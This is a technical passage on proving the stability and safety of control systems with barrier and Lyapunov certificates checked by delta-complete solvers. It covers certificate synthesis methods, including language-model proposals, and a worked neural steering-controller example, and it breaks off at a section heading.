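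In the one-neuron example, take ε = 0.1 and ε' = 0.05. V is at least 0.01 outside the outer ball and at most 0.0025 inside the inner one, and the Lie derivative is below −0.0049 on the rest of |x| ≤ 1. The constants α = 0.007, β = 0.005 and γ = 0.001 leave slack in every condition, so a solver with δ = 0.001 is guaranteed to confirm all three. The proof does not rule out that the system oscillates inside the outer ball forever. Convergence to the exact equilibrium needs a separate proof, for example by linearising the system there.

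The size of the ball largely determines δ. The Lie derivative is usually roughly quadratic near the equilibrium, so halving ε' divides the margin by four. Gao's constants are therefore tiny. For the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, ε is 10⁻¹² and γ is 10⁻²⁵.

### Strict contraction on a lower level

For safety, Gao gives two definitions. A *Type 1 ε-barrier* moves the decrease check from B = 0 to the lower level B = −ε and requires a minimum rate of decrease:

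- for every x in X0, B(x) ≤ −ε;
- there is a γ > 0 such that ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ −γ for every x with B(x) = −ε.

The unsafe states still lie where B > 0. B + ε meets the ordinary conditions, so the region B ≤ −ε is invariant. The belt between B = −ε and B = 0 separates that region from the unsafe states, which proves safety.

The surface B = 0 need not be a barrier itself. In the one-neuron example, B(x) = x² − 1.95² failed as a barrier certificate because trajectories cross x = 1.95 outwards. It passes as a Type 1 barrier with ε = 0.2 because the Lie derivative is −0.054 on the level B = −ε, at |x| = 1.898. The invariant set is therefore B ≤ −ε, not B ≤ 0.

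Gao states that for any ε, the solver can confirm such a barrier if δ is small enough. The slack in the decrease condition comes from γ, because if one value of γ works, every smaller positive value also works and leaves a margin. The condition on the initial set has no such adjustable constant, so the user has to provide the slack. With c = 1 and ε = 0.75, the level B = −ε passes through x = 0.5, the edge of the initial set, and the solver can return "delta-sat" for every δ. Choosing ε = 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.25 in the value of B, while the Lie derivative on the new level is still −0.72.

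### Letting trajectories cross and return

A candidate's level sets may have slightly the wrong shape, so that some trajectories cross outwards before they turn back. No rate condition on the surface can hold there. A *Type 2 ε-barrier* tolerates the excursion if it is short and bounded. Let F(x, t) be the state that the system reaches from x after time t. For a chosen time T, the conditions are

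- for every x in X0, B(x) ≤ −ε;
- there is an ε* with 0 < ε* ≤ ε such that, from every x with B(x) = −ε, B(F(x, t)) ≤ −ε* for all t between 0 and T;
- there is an ε' > ε such that, from every x with B(x) = −ε, B(F(x, T)) ≤ −ε'.

Trajectories may thus leave the region B ≤ −ε, but they must not reach B = 0, and at time T they must be strictly inside the region again. To see that this suffices, suppose a trajectory from X0 reaches B = 0, and consider the last time before that at which B = −ε. By the bound on the excursion, the trajectory takes more than T to get from this crossing to B = 0. But at time T after the crossing, B is below −ε again, so the trajectory must cross B = −ε once more before reaching B = 0, which contradicts the choice of the last crossing.

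Gao plots a two-variable example in which some trajectories that start on the level set B = 0 are outside it at times 0.14 and 0.28. By 0.42, all of them are inside B = −0.1. dReal proved that none goes beyond B = 1, and the unsafe states lie further out. Subtracting 1.1 from B puts these levels into the form used in the definition.

This allows a wider choice of candidates, but the conditions now contain solutions of the differential equation. The solver has to enclose trajectories as well as evaluate f, which moves the relaxed problem from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete. For a neural-network controller, it would have to propagate those enclosures through the network over the whole interval from 0 to T. Checking a Type 1 barrier requires only the network's output on one surface, so it is the natural first choice.

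### Soundness and relative completeness

Soundness means that if a delta-complete solver confirms the ε-Lyapunov conditions, V is an ε-Lyapunov function and the system is ε-stable. This follows because an "unsat" answer is exact for any δ.

*Relative completeness*, the converse, means that for every ε-Lyapunov function there is a δ small enough that any delta-complete solver must confirm it. The proof relies on the constants α, β and γ being adjustable. Given values that work, we can lower α and γ slightly and raise β slightly, keeping β below α, so that every inequality on V and its Lie derivative holds with slack. Because the functions are continuous, some slack remains if the balls and the region also shift a little. Any δ smaller than the remaining slack is small enough.

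This theorem assumes a valid certificate and does not help to find one or give a value for δ. In the one-neuron example, the candidate with c = 1.915 lies just inside the crossover and is valid, but its Lie derivative on the boundary is only about −0.000026. The solver is certain to confirm it only for δ below about 0.000014, roughly seventy times smaller than dReal's default. As c moves closer to the crossover, the candidates remain valid but the required δ approaches zero.

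The theorem also puts no limit on running time. The solver slows down when the condition is tight over a large stretch of surface, because it then needs tiny boxes all along that stretch. A small δ does not by itself make the solver slow. Gao reports that dReal checked an ε-Lyapunov function for a pendulum in 0.01 seconds with γ = 10⁻⁵⁰. Floating-point numbers keep their relative precision near zero, and about 40 halvings shrink an interval from length 1 to length 10⁻¹².

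### The powertrain as a baseline

Gao's barrier experiments all use candidates of the form B(x) = zᵀPz − ℓ, where z is a list of monomials in the state variables, P is a constant matrix and ℓ sets the level. All four are Type 1 barriers.

| System | State variables | Monomials in z | Level ℓ | ε and γ | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 0.1 to 10 | 10⁻² | 0.08 s |
| Time-reversed Van der Pol | 2 | 9 | 90 | 10⁻⁵ | 6.47 s |
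| Moore–Greitzer jet engine | 2 | 5 | 1 to 10 | 10⁻¹ | 13.80 s |
| Powertrain control | 4 | 14 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 428.75 s |

The first three systems have the same number of state variables, but their times differ by a factor of more than 150. The pendulum's certificate is quadratic, while the Van der Pol certificate is a degree-six polynomial whose level set runs close to a closed orbit. Trajectories spiral inwards inside that orbit and escape outside it. The level set at 90 lies inside the orbit, while the one at 110 lies outside and is not a barrier. The certificate's form and its distance from failure therefore affect the time even in two dimensions. Gao notes in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control* that dReal often handles fairly small tanh networks better than polynomials, so a polynomial certificate is not necessarily faster to verify.

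The powertrain model describes an engine whose controller keeps the ratio of air to fuel near its ideal value. Two of its state variables, the intake manifold pressure and the air-fuel ratio, belong to the plant, and the other two belong to the controller. Deshmukh explains in *PWA Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* that one part of the controller estimates the manifold pressure from the mass of air flowing in and uses the estimate to calculate how much air enters the cylinder. The other part, a proportional-integral controller, corrects the fuel according to the current error and its accumulated sum. The closed-loop equations contain a square root and a quotient of polynomials, so methods for purely polynomial systems do not apply directly.

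A proof in about seven minutes for such a system is a substantial result, and it gives a baseline for the method on a hand-designed controller, with four state variables, fixed gains and no neural network. The timing is rough. *Artifact evaluation* (Kong, 2018) gives about six minutes for rerunning all the experiments on a laptop with a six-core processor and 32 GB of memory, which is less than the table's figure for the powertrain alone. Deshmukh lists throttle angle and engine speed as outside inputs to the plant, but the verified system has the form x' = f(x), with no changing inputs. The certificate therefore covers only one fixed operating condition and doesn't apply when a driver presses the pedal.

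The powertrain controller is not gain-scheduled. The closest verified example is a version of the model that has five continuous variables and switches between four modes as the driver's input changes. The tool C2E2 computed an enclosure of that version's reachable states for a given set of switching signals, without using a barrier certificate.

In principle, the same barrier conditions apply to a gain schedule. If the controller interpolates between neighbouring table entries, f has a separate formula in each cell, and the solver checks the decrease condition once for every cell the surface crosses. If the gains jump between cells, the solver should check both formulas on the shared boundary. The Lie derivative is linear in f, so if B decreases under both velocities, it also decreases under any weighted average of them. The number of queries grows with the number of cells, but each query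 has the same number of state variables as before.

### Choosing the domain, the margin and delta

The choices depend on one another, so their order matters.

1. **Domain.** Pick a closed, bounded box that contains the whole surface B = −ε in its interior, and confirm with a separate query that the surface does not touch the box's faces. Leave out states at which f is undefined. In the powertrain model, for instance, the expression under the square root must not be negative.
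2. **Level.** Estimate the largest value of B on the initial set and the smallest on the unsafe set. Place the level between them, with a gap on both sides.
3. **Margin.** Sample the surface, or run a local optimiser on it, to find where the Lie derivative comes closest to zero. If its value there is −m, set γ to about half of m.
4. **Tolerance.** Choose δ well below (m − γ)/(1 + K), where K is the most that the Lie derivative rises per unit change in the level.

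The 1 in the last formula accounts for weakening the inequality, and K accounts for weakening the equation. For c = 1.9 in the one-neuron example, with γ = 0, m is 0.047 and K is about 0.82, which reproduces the threshold of 0.026. Sampling tends to overestimate m because it can miss the worst state, so one tenth of the formula's value is a sensible starting δ.

Since δ is an absolute number, its size is hard to interpret unless B and the state variables have sensible units. Rescaling B so that its typical Lie derivative is about 1 makes δ easier to judge. But rescaling does not make a fragile barrier robust, because m changes by the same factor.

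If the solver returns "delta-sat", the user should evaluate the returned point with exact or high-precision arithmetic. The point usually lies slightly off the boundary, so it can falsely suggest a violation. For c = 1.9 and δ = 0.1, the solver may return x = 1.92, where the Lie derivative is +0.016. Moving the point to the boundary at x = 1.9 changes the derivative to −0.047. With more state variables, a few steps along the gradient of B bring the point back to the boundary.

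| Lie derivative on the surface | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| zero or positive | the decrease condition fails | shrink the set by lowering the level; reject the candidate if no suitable level works |
| between −γ and 0 | B decreases here, but more slowly than required | reduce γ and δ, or lower the level |
| −γ or below | the tolerance may have caused the answer | divide δ by ten and run the query again |

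The last row applies only to the point the solver returned, since a real violation may exist elsewhere. If the solver keeps returning points whose Lie derivatives approach zero as δ decreases, the surface probably touches a state where the condition has no margin. Shrinking the set is then better than reducing δ again. In the one-neuron example, lowering c from 1.915 to 1.9 makes the margin about 1,800 times larger while shortening the interval by less than one per cent.

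The same procedure works for the initial and unsafe sets, except that the user evaluates B instead of its Lie derivative. If shrinking the set would exclude some initial states, the user needs a candidate with a different shape.

### When a robust certificate must exist

Repeated failures may mean that no certificate with a margin exists. *Converse theorems* give conditions under which a safe system must have a barrier function. Liu quotes one by Ratschan, which assumes that the system stays safe under every disturbance up to some positive size, that the unsafe set surrounds a bounded region, and that the closure of the initial set does not meet the unsafe set. Under these assumptions, there is a function that separates the two sets and strictly decreases on its zero surface (with the sign convention used here).

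Liu's own theorem is stronger, and its proof shows where the margin comes from. Let Ω be the closure of the set of states the system can reach under disturbances of size up to δ. Here δ bounds a physical disturbance, not the solver's error. Liu shows that under any smaller disturbance, trajectories starting near Ω converge to it. Otherwise the unused part of the disturbance could push a trajectory from inside Ω to a point outside, which would contradict the definition of Ω. A classical theorem then gives a Lyapunov function V that is zero on Ω and decreases along trajectories outside it. Liu's barrier is V − c for a small constant c.

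We can do this by hand for the one-neuron system. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.5 under disturbances up to 0.5, the state can approach |x| = 0.67 but never pass it. Let V be zero for |x| ≤ 0.67 and (|x| − 0.67)² beyond. With c = 0.01, the barrier V = c lies at |x| = 0.77, where the undisturbed velocity is 0.52 inwards, so even a disturbance of 0.5 can't reverse it.

The construction also yields a Type 1 barrier when Ω is bounded. V − c equals −c on the initial set, so for any ε below c there is a gap between that set and the level −ε. The Lie derivative stays below some negative constant on that level. By relative completeness, there is then a δ at which the solver must confirm the barrier. A robustly safe system therefore has a certificate that a delta-complete solver can check, given enough time.

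This construction of V is little help in finding a certificate, because it requires knowing Ω, which a barrier certificate is meant to make unnecessary. On a bounded region, a polynomial can approximate V and its gradient arbitrarily closely, so a polynomial certificate also exists, but the theorem does not limit its degree.

Liu notes that Ratschan's proof seems to assume a separation between Ω and the unsafe set without proving it. For x' = −x with disturbances up to 0.2, trajectories from |x| ≤ 0.1 get arbitrarily close to |x| = 0.2 without reaching it. If the unsafe set begins at |x| = 0.2, the system is safe under those disturbances, but no barrier can withstand all of them.

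### Robust safety without an initial gap

Requiring a gap between the starting states and the unsafe states causes a problem for proofs by induction. For a control loop that repeats forever, the usual proof picks a set and shows that every step starting in the set also ends in it. The states outside the set are then treated as unsafe, and a step may start on the edge of the set, so no gap is possible at time zero.

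Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, illustrate this with a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. Its controller sets the velocity at least once every half time unit, and sets it to 1 if the cart is at −1 or below. A cart that starts at −2 is on the edge of the safe set but moves inwards at once. Platzer and Qian therefore require the state only to be safe at time zero, but to lie in the interior of the safe set at every later time up to a fixed limit. They call this *topological robustness*.

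On a bounded time interval, topological robustness is a weaker condition than safety under a small constant disturbance, which Ratschan's and Liu's theorems assume. For example, suppose x' = v and v' = 1, starting from x = v = 0, with x ≥ 0 as the safe set. The position is t²/2, so the system enters the interior of the safe set immediately and is topologically robust. Subtracting any positive constant from x', however small, makes x negative at first, but the system stays safe if the disturbance starts at zero and grows slowly enough with time.

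Platzer and Qian prove that an algorithm can find a symbolic proof whenever a system is robustly safe in this sense, provided that the differential equations are polynomial, the sets are bounded and described by polynomial inequalities, and the time is bounded. Given a perturbation level δ, a second algorithm either produces such a proof or correctly reports that the system is not safe under perturbations of that level. It handles the first instants symbolically, using Taylor approximations, until the trajectory has moved away from the edge, and then handles the remaining time numerically.

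Unlike an "unsat" from dReal, the resulting proof can be checked by a separate theorem prover such as KeYmaera X. Because of the restriction to polynomials, the method does not apply directly to tanh networks. One can replace each neuron y = tanh(v) by an extra state variable with the polynomial equation y' = (1 − y²)v', but its starting value still has to equal tanh(v), which no polynomial inequality expresses exactly. A polynomial enclosure of the starting values would restore the required form, with one extra state variable per neuron.

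## Finding a barrier certificate to check

A delta-complete solver can prove that a given function is a barrier certificate, but something else has to supply the function. dReal's exists-forall mode can search for coefficients, but it needed 44 seconds to find three, and networks have far more. If all three queries return "unsat", the candidate is a valid certificate, whether it came from an optimiser, a training run or a guess.

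A more flexible form of candidate can prove a larger set safe, but it is harder to check. A closed quadratic surface is an ellipsoid. If the states from which the system stays safe form a bent or lopsided region, even the best ellipsoid inside it leaves out many of them. A high-degree polynomial or a neural network can follow the region's edge and include more of these states. But its formula is longer, which makes the solver's interval bounds looser, and its surface runs closer to states where the decrease condition fails, as in Gao's Van der Pol example.

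### Polynomial candidates

The simplest method fits a polynomial template to simulations. The user picks a form such as B(x) = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂² − ℓ, simulates the closed loop, and looks for coefficients that make B decrease along the recorded trajectories. Each recorded state gives one linear inequality in the coefficients, so a linear program can find them, as Tuncali and colleagues do for their steering controller. This stage needs only a simulator, so the network can be any size. The resulting B is short and easy to check, although the decrease condition still includes the network. If the template contains no valid certificate, more data won't help. A larger template might, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of state variables. A general polynomial of degree six has 28 coefficients with two state variables and 3,003 with eight.

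*Sum-of-squares optimisation* works from the equations instead. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative, and a convex optimiser can search for such sums. Suppose the unsafe set is where g(x) ≥ 0. The optimiser looks for a B and a sum of squares s such that B − s·g − ε is also a sum of squares, for some ε > 0. On the unsafe set, s·g is at least 0, so B is at least ε. For the decrease condition, −∇B·f − λB − ε must also be a sum of squares, where λ can be any polynomial. This expression multiplies the unknown λ by the unknown B, so the problem is no longer convex. Users either fix λ in advance or use the stricter convex condition from Prajna's thesis.

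This method assumes that the plant, the controller and the sets are all polynomial. Its output can also be hard to check. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, ran the sum-of-squares tool SOSTOOLS on eight benchmarks. It produced candidates for five of them, in 8 to 26 seconds each. The exact solver Z3 then verified one, refuted one and reached the 60-second time limit on the other three. The optimiser works in floating-point arithmetic, and its candidates had coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal places, which exact solvers handle badly even after rounding.

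### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A trained network can represent functions that a fixed template can't, but it is trained on only finitely many states. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* therefore alternates training with checking, and adds the counterexamples that the solver finds to the training data. Peruffo and colleagues run this loop as follows.

1. **Sample.** Draw 500 to 1,000 random states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the region of interest.
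2. **Train.** Adjust the weights of the network B to reduce a loss that measures how badly the samples violate the three conditions.
3. **Query.** Ask the solver for a state that violates a condition. If none exists, stop, because B is a barrier certificate.
4. **Add.** Put the violating state into the sample set and return to step 2.

The decrease condition is hard to apply at step 2 because a random sample almost never lies exactly on B = 0. The training therefore uses samples in a belt around the surface. When the loss penalised samples in the belt that violated the condition, training could lower the loss by moving the belt to where there were no samples. Peruffo and colleagues prevented this by instead rewarding samples in the belt that satisfy the condition.

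At step 3, the decrease query is the slowest because it has the longest formula and concerns a thin surface. The loop runs it only after the other two queries have returned "unsat". At step 4, training on a single state may improve the network only slightly, so the program also adds random points around that state and moves them along the gradient to increase the violation.

The one-neuron system x' = x − 2 tanh(x) shows what happens when the solver returns a point that satisfies the δ-relaxed query but not the exact one. The candidates have the form x² − c², and δ is 0.1.

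| Round | c | Solver's answer | Lie derivative at the returned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | delta-sat at x = 1.95 | +0.11, a real violation |
| 2 | 1.9 | delta-sat at x = 1.9 | −0.047, a near miss |
| 3 | 1.8 | unsat | |

The second answer is spurious, but adding it to the samples can't make a later proof wrong, since only "unsat" ends the loop successfully. Whether it helps depends on the margin in the loss. If the loss requires a Lie derivative of at most −0.15, the state at 1.9 violates the requirement, and training moves the boundary inwards to give a candidate with more margin. If the loss only requires a negative value, the new sample already satisfies it and gives no reason to change the candidate, so the solver may return the same state forever. The margin in the loss should therefore be comfortably larger than δ.

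Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶, so the tolerance should cause few spurious states. They deliberately allow others when the decrease query times out. The solver then searches for a positive Lie derivative anywhere in the belt |B| < 0.05, which is easier, but the state it finds may not lie on the boundary. They report that training on such states makes the next candidate more robust but takes extra rounds.

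The loop is not guaranteed to end, because each round fixes violations at only finitely many states and retraining can create new ones elsewhere. If it keeps running, the network may be too small to represent any valid certificate, the system may be unsafe, or training may simply not have found a certificate that exists. The loop provides no way to tell which. dReal's exists-forall procedure always ends, but it would be impractical for even a small network, since one with two inputs and ten neurons already has 41 constants to find.

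### Results from Peruffo and colleagues and from Fossil

Peruffo and colleagues' loop produced a proof for all eight benchmarks they tried, in at most eight rounds each, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. dReal checked each of the first four, which have two or three state variables, in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. An earlier method, which trained once on a uniform grid and verified only at the end, took 11 to 1,003 seconds for the same checks on faster hardware. For a three-variable model of an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, the earlier method used a grid of about two million samples, while the loop started with 500.

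The neuron counts are easy to misread because most of these networks have polynomial activations, so the solver receives an ordinary polynomial. The obstacle certificate, for example, has ten neurons of degree at most two, so it is a quadratic in three variables with just ten coefficients.

The three largest benchmarks are linear systems with four, six and eight state variables. Their certificates have two neurons with linear activations, so the surface B = 0 is flat. Z3 took 0.17, 1.3 and 75 seconds to check the certificates. The network stayed the same, so the increase in time comes from the added state variables and the longer plant equation.

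A plane always reaches the edge of the region of interest, here a ball of radius 4, so these proofs cover a trajectory only until it leaves the ball. In the eight-variable system, the last variable changes at a rate of −14,399 at the centre of the initial set, so the trajectory starting there leaves the ball after about 0.0003 time units. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method can prove an eight-variable system safe for all time.

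The decrease query also has a gap because it looks for a Lie derivative above 0 instead of at least 0. An "unsat" result then proves only the weak version of the condition, which Liu showed to be unsound. The flat certificates are unaffected because their gradient is a nonzero constant. The curved ones need the query repeated with "≥".

The same group developed the loop into a tool called Fossil. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) describe its second version in *Fossil 2.0*, which can use Z3, dReal or cvc5 as the verifier. They ran each benchmark ten times with different random starting weights. On a two-variable safety problem, with a certificate of five sigmoid neurons, the first version succeeded in one run out of ten and took 100 seconds, while the second succeeded in all ten and took 7 seconds on average. On another problem, with two layers of ten sigmoid neurons, the success rate rose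 from 50% to 100% and the average time fell from 102 to 29 seconds.

Fossil 2.0 was less reliable on its largest safety benchmark, which has eight state variables. Using ten linear neurons, it succeeded in 70% of runs, in 124 seconds on average. Edwards and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it hadn't finished after 25 rounds, so the failed runs don't show whether the system is safe.

### Training the controller as well

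Fossil 2.0 can also train a controller together with the certificate. This is easier than verifying an existing controller, because training can change the controller wherever the certificate is hard to satisfy. The controllers in its benchmarks have only one hidden layer, with fewer than ten neurons.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) train the controller and certificate networks under one loss. The controller has five ReLU neurons. The certificate has ten neurons and uses a smoothed ReLU, because its gradient would be undefined at a kink. Training needs no simulation, only states from a grid, which is 256 by 256 in the two-variable steering example. When the loss reaches zero, the result is checked with iSAT3, a solver based on interval constraint propagation. Zhao and colleagues speed up the check by replacing the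 smoothed ReLU and its derivative with piecewise linear functions and error bounds.

If the check fails, Zhao and colleagues raise the margins in the loss and train further, without adding counterexamples. For a car steering towards a straight path, the check failed when training required only a non-positive Lie derivative on the samples near the boundary. It succeeded once training required the derivative to be −0.01 or less.

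A larger margin in the Lie derivative doesn't always help. Suppose the system moves with speed 100, and the gradient of B has length 1 and makes an angle of 91 degrees with the direction of motion. The Lie derivative is then about −1.7, but an error of two degrees in the gradient's direction makes it +1.7, and the piecewise linear approximation can cause such errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a term that divides the Lie derivative by the speed and the gradient's length, so that training widens the angle. They used it for both of their three-variable systems.

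The table shows the time spent on checking alone. For Fossil 2.0, it is the average total time minus the average training time.

| Source | State variables | Certificate | Trained controller | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo and colleagues, obstacle | 3 | quadratic | none | 0.01 s |
| Peruffo and colleagues, linear system | 8 | linear | none | 75 s |
| Edwards and colleagues | 3 | 15 tanh neurons | under 10 neurons | 10 s |
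| Edwards and colleagues | 8 | linear | none | 93 s |
| Zhao and colleagues, car | 2 | 10 smoothed ReLU neurons | 5 ReLU neurons | 8 s |
| Zhao and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | 10 smoothed ReLU neurons | 5 ReLU neurons | 15 s |
| Zhao and colleagues, bicycle | 3 | 10 smoothed ReLU neurons | 5 ReLU neurons | 1,345 s |
| Zhao and colleagues, polynomial system | 3 | 10 smoothed ReLU neurons | 5 ReLU neurons | 6,071 s |

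The solvers and computers differ, so only large differences in checking time are meaningful. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, going from two state variables to three made the check at least 88 times slower with the same number of neurons. The plant's nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the times, because the plant that took longest to check was polynomial, while the bicycle has sines and cosines. The certificate's form also matters a great deal. The three-variable checks took anywhere from a hundredth of a second to well over an hour and a half.

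A certificate obtained this way proves only safety. Zhao and colleagues' first verified steering controller kept the car within its limits but let it settle far from the path, so they had to add more loss terms to make the car follow the path closely.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) combine a similar loop with sum-of-squares optimisation for deep controllers. Their tool, NBCRL, first trains a controller by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It then encloses the controller between polynomials and searches for a neural certificate that works for the whole enclosure. If the search fails, NBCRL uses the failed certificate to add a penalty to the reward and trains the controller again. Zhao, Ren and colleagues report results for nonlinear systems with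 up to 12 state variables.

The enclosure reduces the margin. For |x| ≤ 1, tanh(x) differs from x − x³/3 by at most 0.095. With this enclosure, the velocity of the one-neuron system at x = 1 is at most −0.333 + 2 × 0.095, or about −0.14, so the Lie derivative of x² − 1 is at most about −0.29. The candidate still passes because this bound is negative, but the true Lie derivative is −1.05. A loose enclosure of a deep network could eliminate the margin entirely.

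### Training until the loss is a proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate check. During training, it passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples. The sets are *zonotopes*, shapes such as parallelograms and their higher-dimensional relatives, which take little computation to pass through a linear layer. At each nonlinear layer, the program encloses the true set of outputs in a slightly larger zonotope.

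In every training step, the program bounds B over the entire initial and unsafe sets. It then splits the region of interest into pieces, discards those that can't contain a zero of B, and bounds the Lie derivative over the rest. The loss penalises any bound on the wrong side of zero. A loss of zero therefore means that all three conditions hold at every state. A positive loss is less informative than a counterexample, because the candidate may violate a condition or the bounds may be too loose.

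On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, set-based training succeeded in all ten runs of each. On the eight-variable linear system, it took 1.0 second on average, while Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. PRoTECT, a recent sum-of-squares tool, took 67.8 seconds on that system and solved only six of the 13 benchmarks. Fossil was faster than set-based training on four benchmarks. The clearest case was a two-variable system with an exponential term, where Fossil took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

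These results give little evidence about curved certificates in many dimensions. Kranzlmüller and colleagues used a single linear layer as the network for every benchmark with more than three state variables, so the certificate was again a plane. The trajectories in the benchmarks with five, seven and nine variables are also short. The first variable grows at a rate of about 1 in a box only 0.6 wide, so every trajectory leaves the box within about 0.6 time units.

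Their comparison of network architectures shows the trade-off between richness and checking time more directly. On the four-variable linear system, a single linear layer succeeded in every run and took about a second. A network with two nonlinear layers succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs and took between 99 and 440 seconds on average, depending on how finely the program split the region. On the exponential system, the linear layer never succeeded, while the deeper network succeeded in up to 90% of runs and took about 12 seconds. It makes sense to start with the simplest form and add layers or raise the degree only when it fails.

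### Language models

A language model can propose a certificate as a formula, choosing both its form and its coefficients. It needs written equations for the plant, and it tends to produce short expressions that suit a solver.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which also need a controller. A single prompt to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a valid answer for 41 of the 100, and one to ChatGPT-4o for 17. The paper then adds a loop that retrieves a similar solved problem as an example, tests each proposal on 5,000 samples, sends those that pass to Z3, cvc5 or Yices, and returns any violations to the model as feedback. The loop raised the scores to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46 for ChatGPT-4o.

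Part of the gain comes from more attempts, since the loop allows up to 25 proposals per problem. But Claude's first proposal solved 49 problems, so the retrieved examples probably helped too.

One of the solved systems has four state variables:

x₁' = −x₁ + 4.5, x₂' = x₁ − x₂ − 3, x₃' = −0.5x₃, x₄' = −0.3x₄.

The model proposed B(x) = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25, whose zero level set is a sphere of radius 5 centred on the equilibrium. The Lie derivative of B is easy to check by hand. With y₁ = x₁ − 4.5 and y₂ = x₂ − 1.5, it is −2(y₁² − y₁y₂ + y₂²) − x₃² − 0.6x₄², which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

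The ten problems that Claude didn't solve involve combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms, on which the solvers often timed out. Taheri and colleagues let the program replace such terms with Taylor polynomials when a solver can't handle them. Unless someone bounds the approximation error, the proof applies only to the approximated system.

Both models are now old, and later work has gone further. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model fine-tuned to write certificates had a higher success rate and was more efficient than existing numerical and neural methods. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark of 105 stability and safety problems and accepts no Taylor approximations. Its language-model loop solved 81 of the problems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback.

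Cao and colleagues treat "delta-sat" as inconclusive. They pass queries that return this result or time out to a language model, which writes a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step. Of the 81 certificates, 22 had at least one condition that SMT solvers alone did not resolve. However, the time limit was only 30 seconds per condition, whereas Gao's powertrain check took seven minutes.

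One of their examples suggests that a better formulation could sometimes replace the Lean proof. The system has two state variables and a cosine term, and the certificate's boundary is the unit circle. Z3 and Yices don't support the cosine, cvc5 timed out, and dReal couldn't run because the problem doesn't bound the state. Lean accepted the model's third proof attempt, which shows that the Lie derivative is at most −0.3 on the circle (with the sign convention used here). Every point of the unit circle has coordinates between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds to the decrease query doesn't change its solutions. dReal could then run, and with a margin of 0.3 and its default δ of 0.001, it would have to return "unsat" if given enough time.

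In both benchmarks, the controller is a short formula written by the language model, not a trained network. For an existing network with thousands of weights, the language model could still propose a certificate from the plant's equations and a description of the controller's behaviour, but the solver would then have to check the decrease condition with the full network included.

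## A trained steering controller verified from start to finish

In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues showed that checking the decrease condition with the full network in the formula is practical for at least one small plant, a car steered by a network of up to 1,000 neurons. They call their work the first attempt to verify a closed-loop model of this kind, and caution that they had not yet tried a real-world design. The example is small enough to follow every step.

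### The car and its controller

The car drives in a plane at constant speed V, and the controller sets only its turn rate u. The car's position (x, y) and its heading φ, measured clockwise from the y-axis, satisfy x' = V sin φ, y' = V cos φ and φ' = u. Engineers call this model the *Dubins car*. It leaves out tyre slip, inertia and steering delay.

To follow a straight line, the controller needs two measurements. The distance error d is the car's distance from the line, positive on the left. The angle error θ is the line's direction φ₀ minus the car's heading. Tuncali and colleagues write the first error equation as

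d' = −V sin(φ₀ − θ) cos φ₀ + V cos(φ₀ − θ) sin φ₀.

By the formula for the sine of a difference, the right-hand side equals V sin(φ₀ − (φ₀ − θ)), which is V sin θ. Since φ₀ is constant, θ' = −u. With h for the network, the closed loop is

d' = V sin θ, θ' = −h(d, θ).

The line's direction and the car's position along it have both dropped out, which leaves two state variables instead of three.

The car starts within 1 unit of the line and within π/16 (about 11 degrees) of its direction. It is unsafe when more than 5 units from the line or when its angle error is very close to π/2 (perpendicular to the line).

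The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of tanh neurons and one output. Tuncali and colleagues trained it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws many sets of weights at random, simulates the car with each, and shifts the next draw towards the sets with the lowest objective values. For ten neurons, they drew 152 sets per round for at most 50 rounds. The objective sums 100d² + 100,000θ² + 100u² over a simulated drive along a path of straight segments and adds a penalty for finishing away from the path's end. The objective includes neither the safety limits nor a certificate, so the training did nothing to make the network easy to verify.

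### Fitting a quadratic to simulations

The candidate barrier is B = W − ℓ, where W(d, θ) = pd² + 2qdθ + rθ² and ℓ is a constant chosen later. A linear program finds p, q and r from simulations with random starting states, requiring W to be positive and to decrease at every recorded state. Solving the linear program takes one to two seconds for every network width.

The cross term 2qdθ is essential. Without it (q = 0), the Lie derivative of pd² + rθ² is 2pd·V sin θ − 2rθ·h(d, θ). This is zero whenever the car is driving parallel to the line (θ = 0), whatever the network outputs. With the cross term, the Lie derivative at θ = 0 is −2qd·h(d, 0), which is negative if q is positive and the network steers the car back towards the line.

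A controller with one neuron makes the calculation concrete. Take V = 1, h = tanh(d + 4θ) and W = d² + 2dθ + 4θ². The Lie derivative is

2(d + θ) sin θ − 2(d + 4θ) tanh(d + 4θ).

The second term never increases W, because d + 4θ and its tanh have the same sign. Between the initial rectangle and the safety limits, the whole expression stays below about −0.21, so W decreases throughout that region.

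### The decrease query

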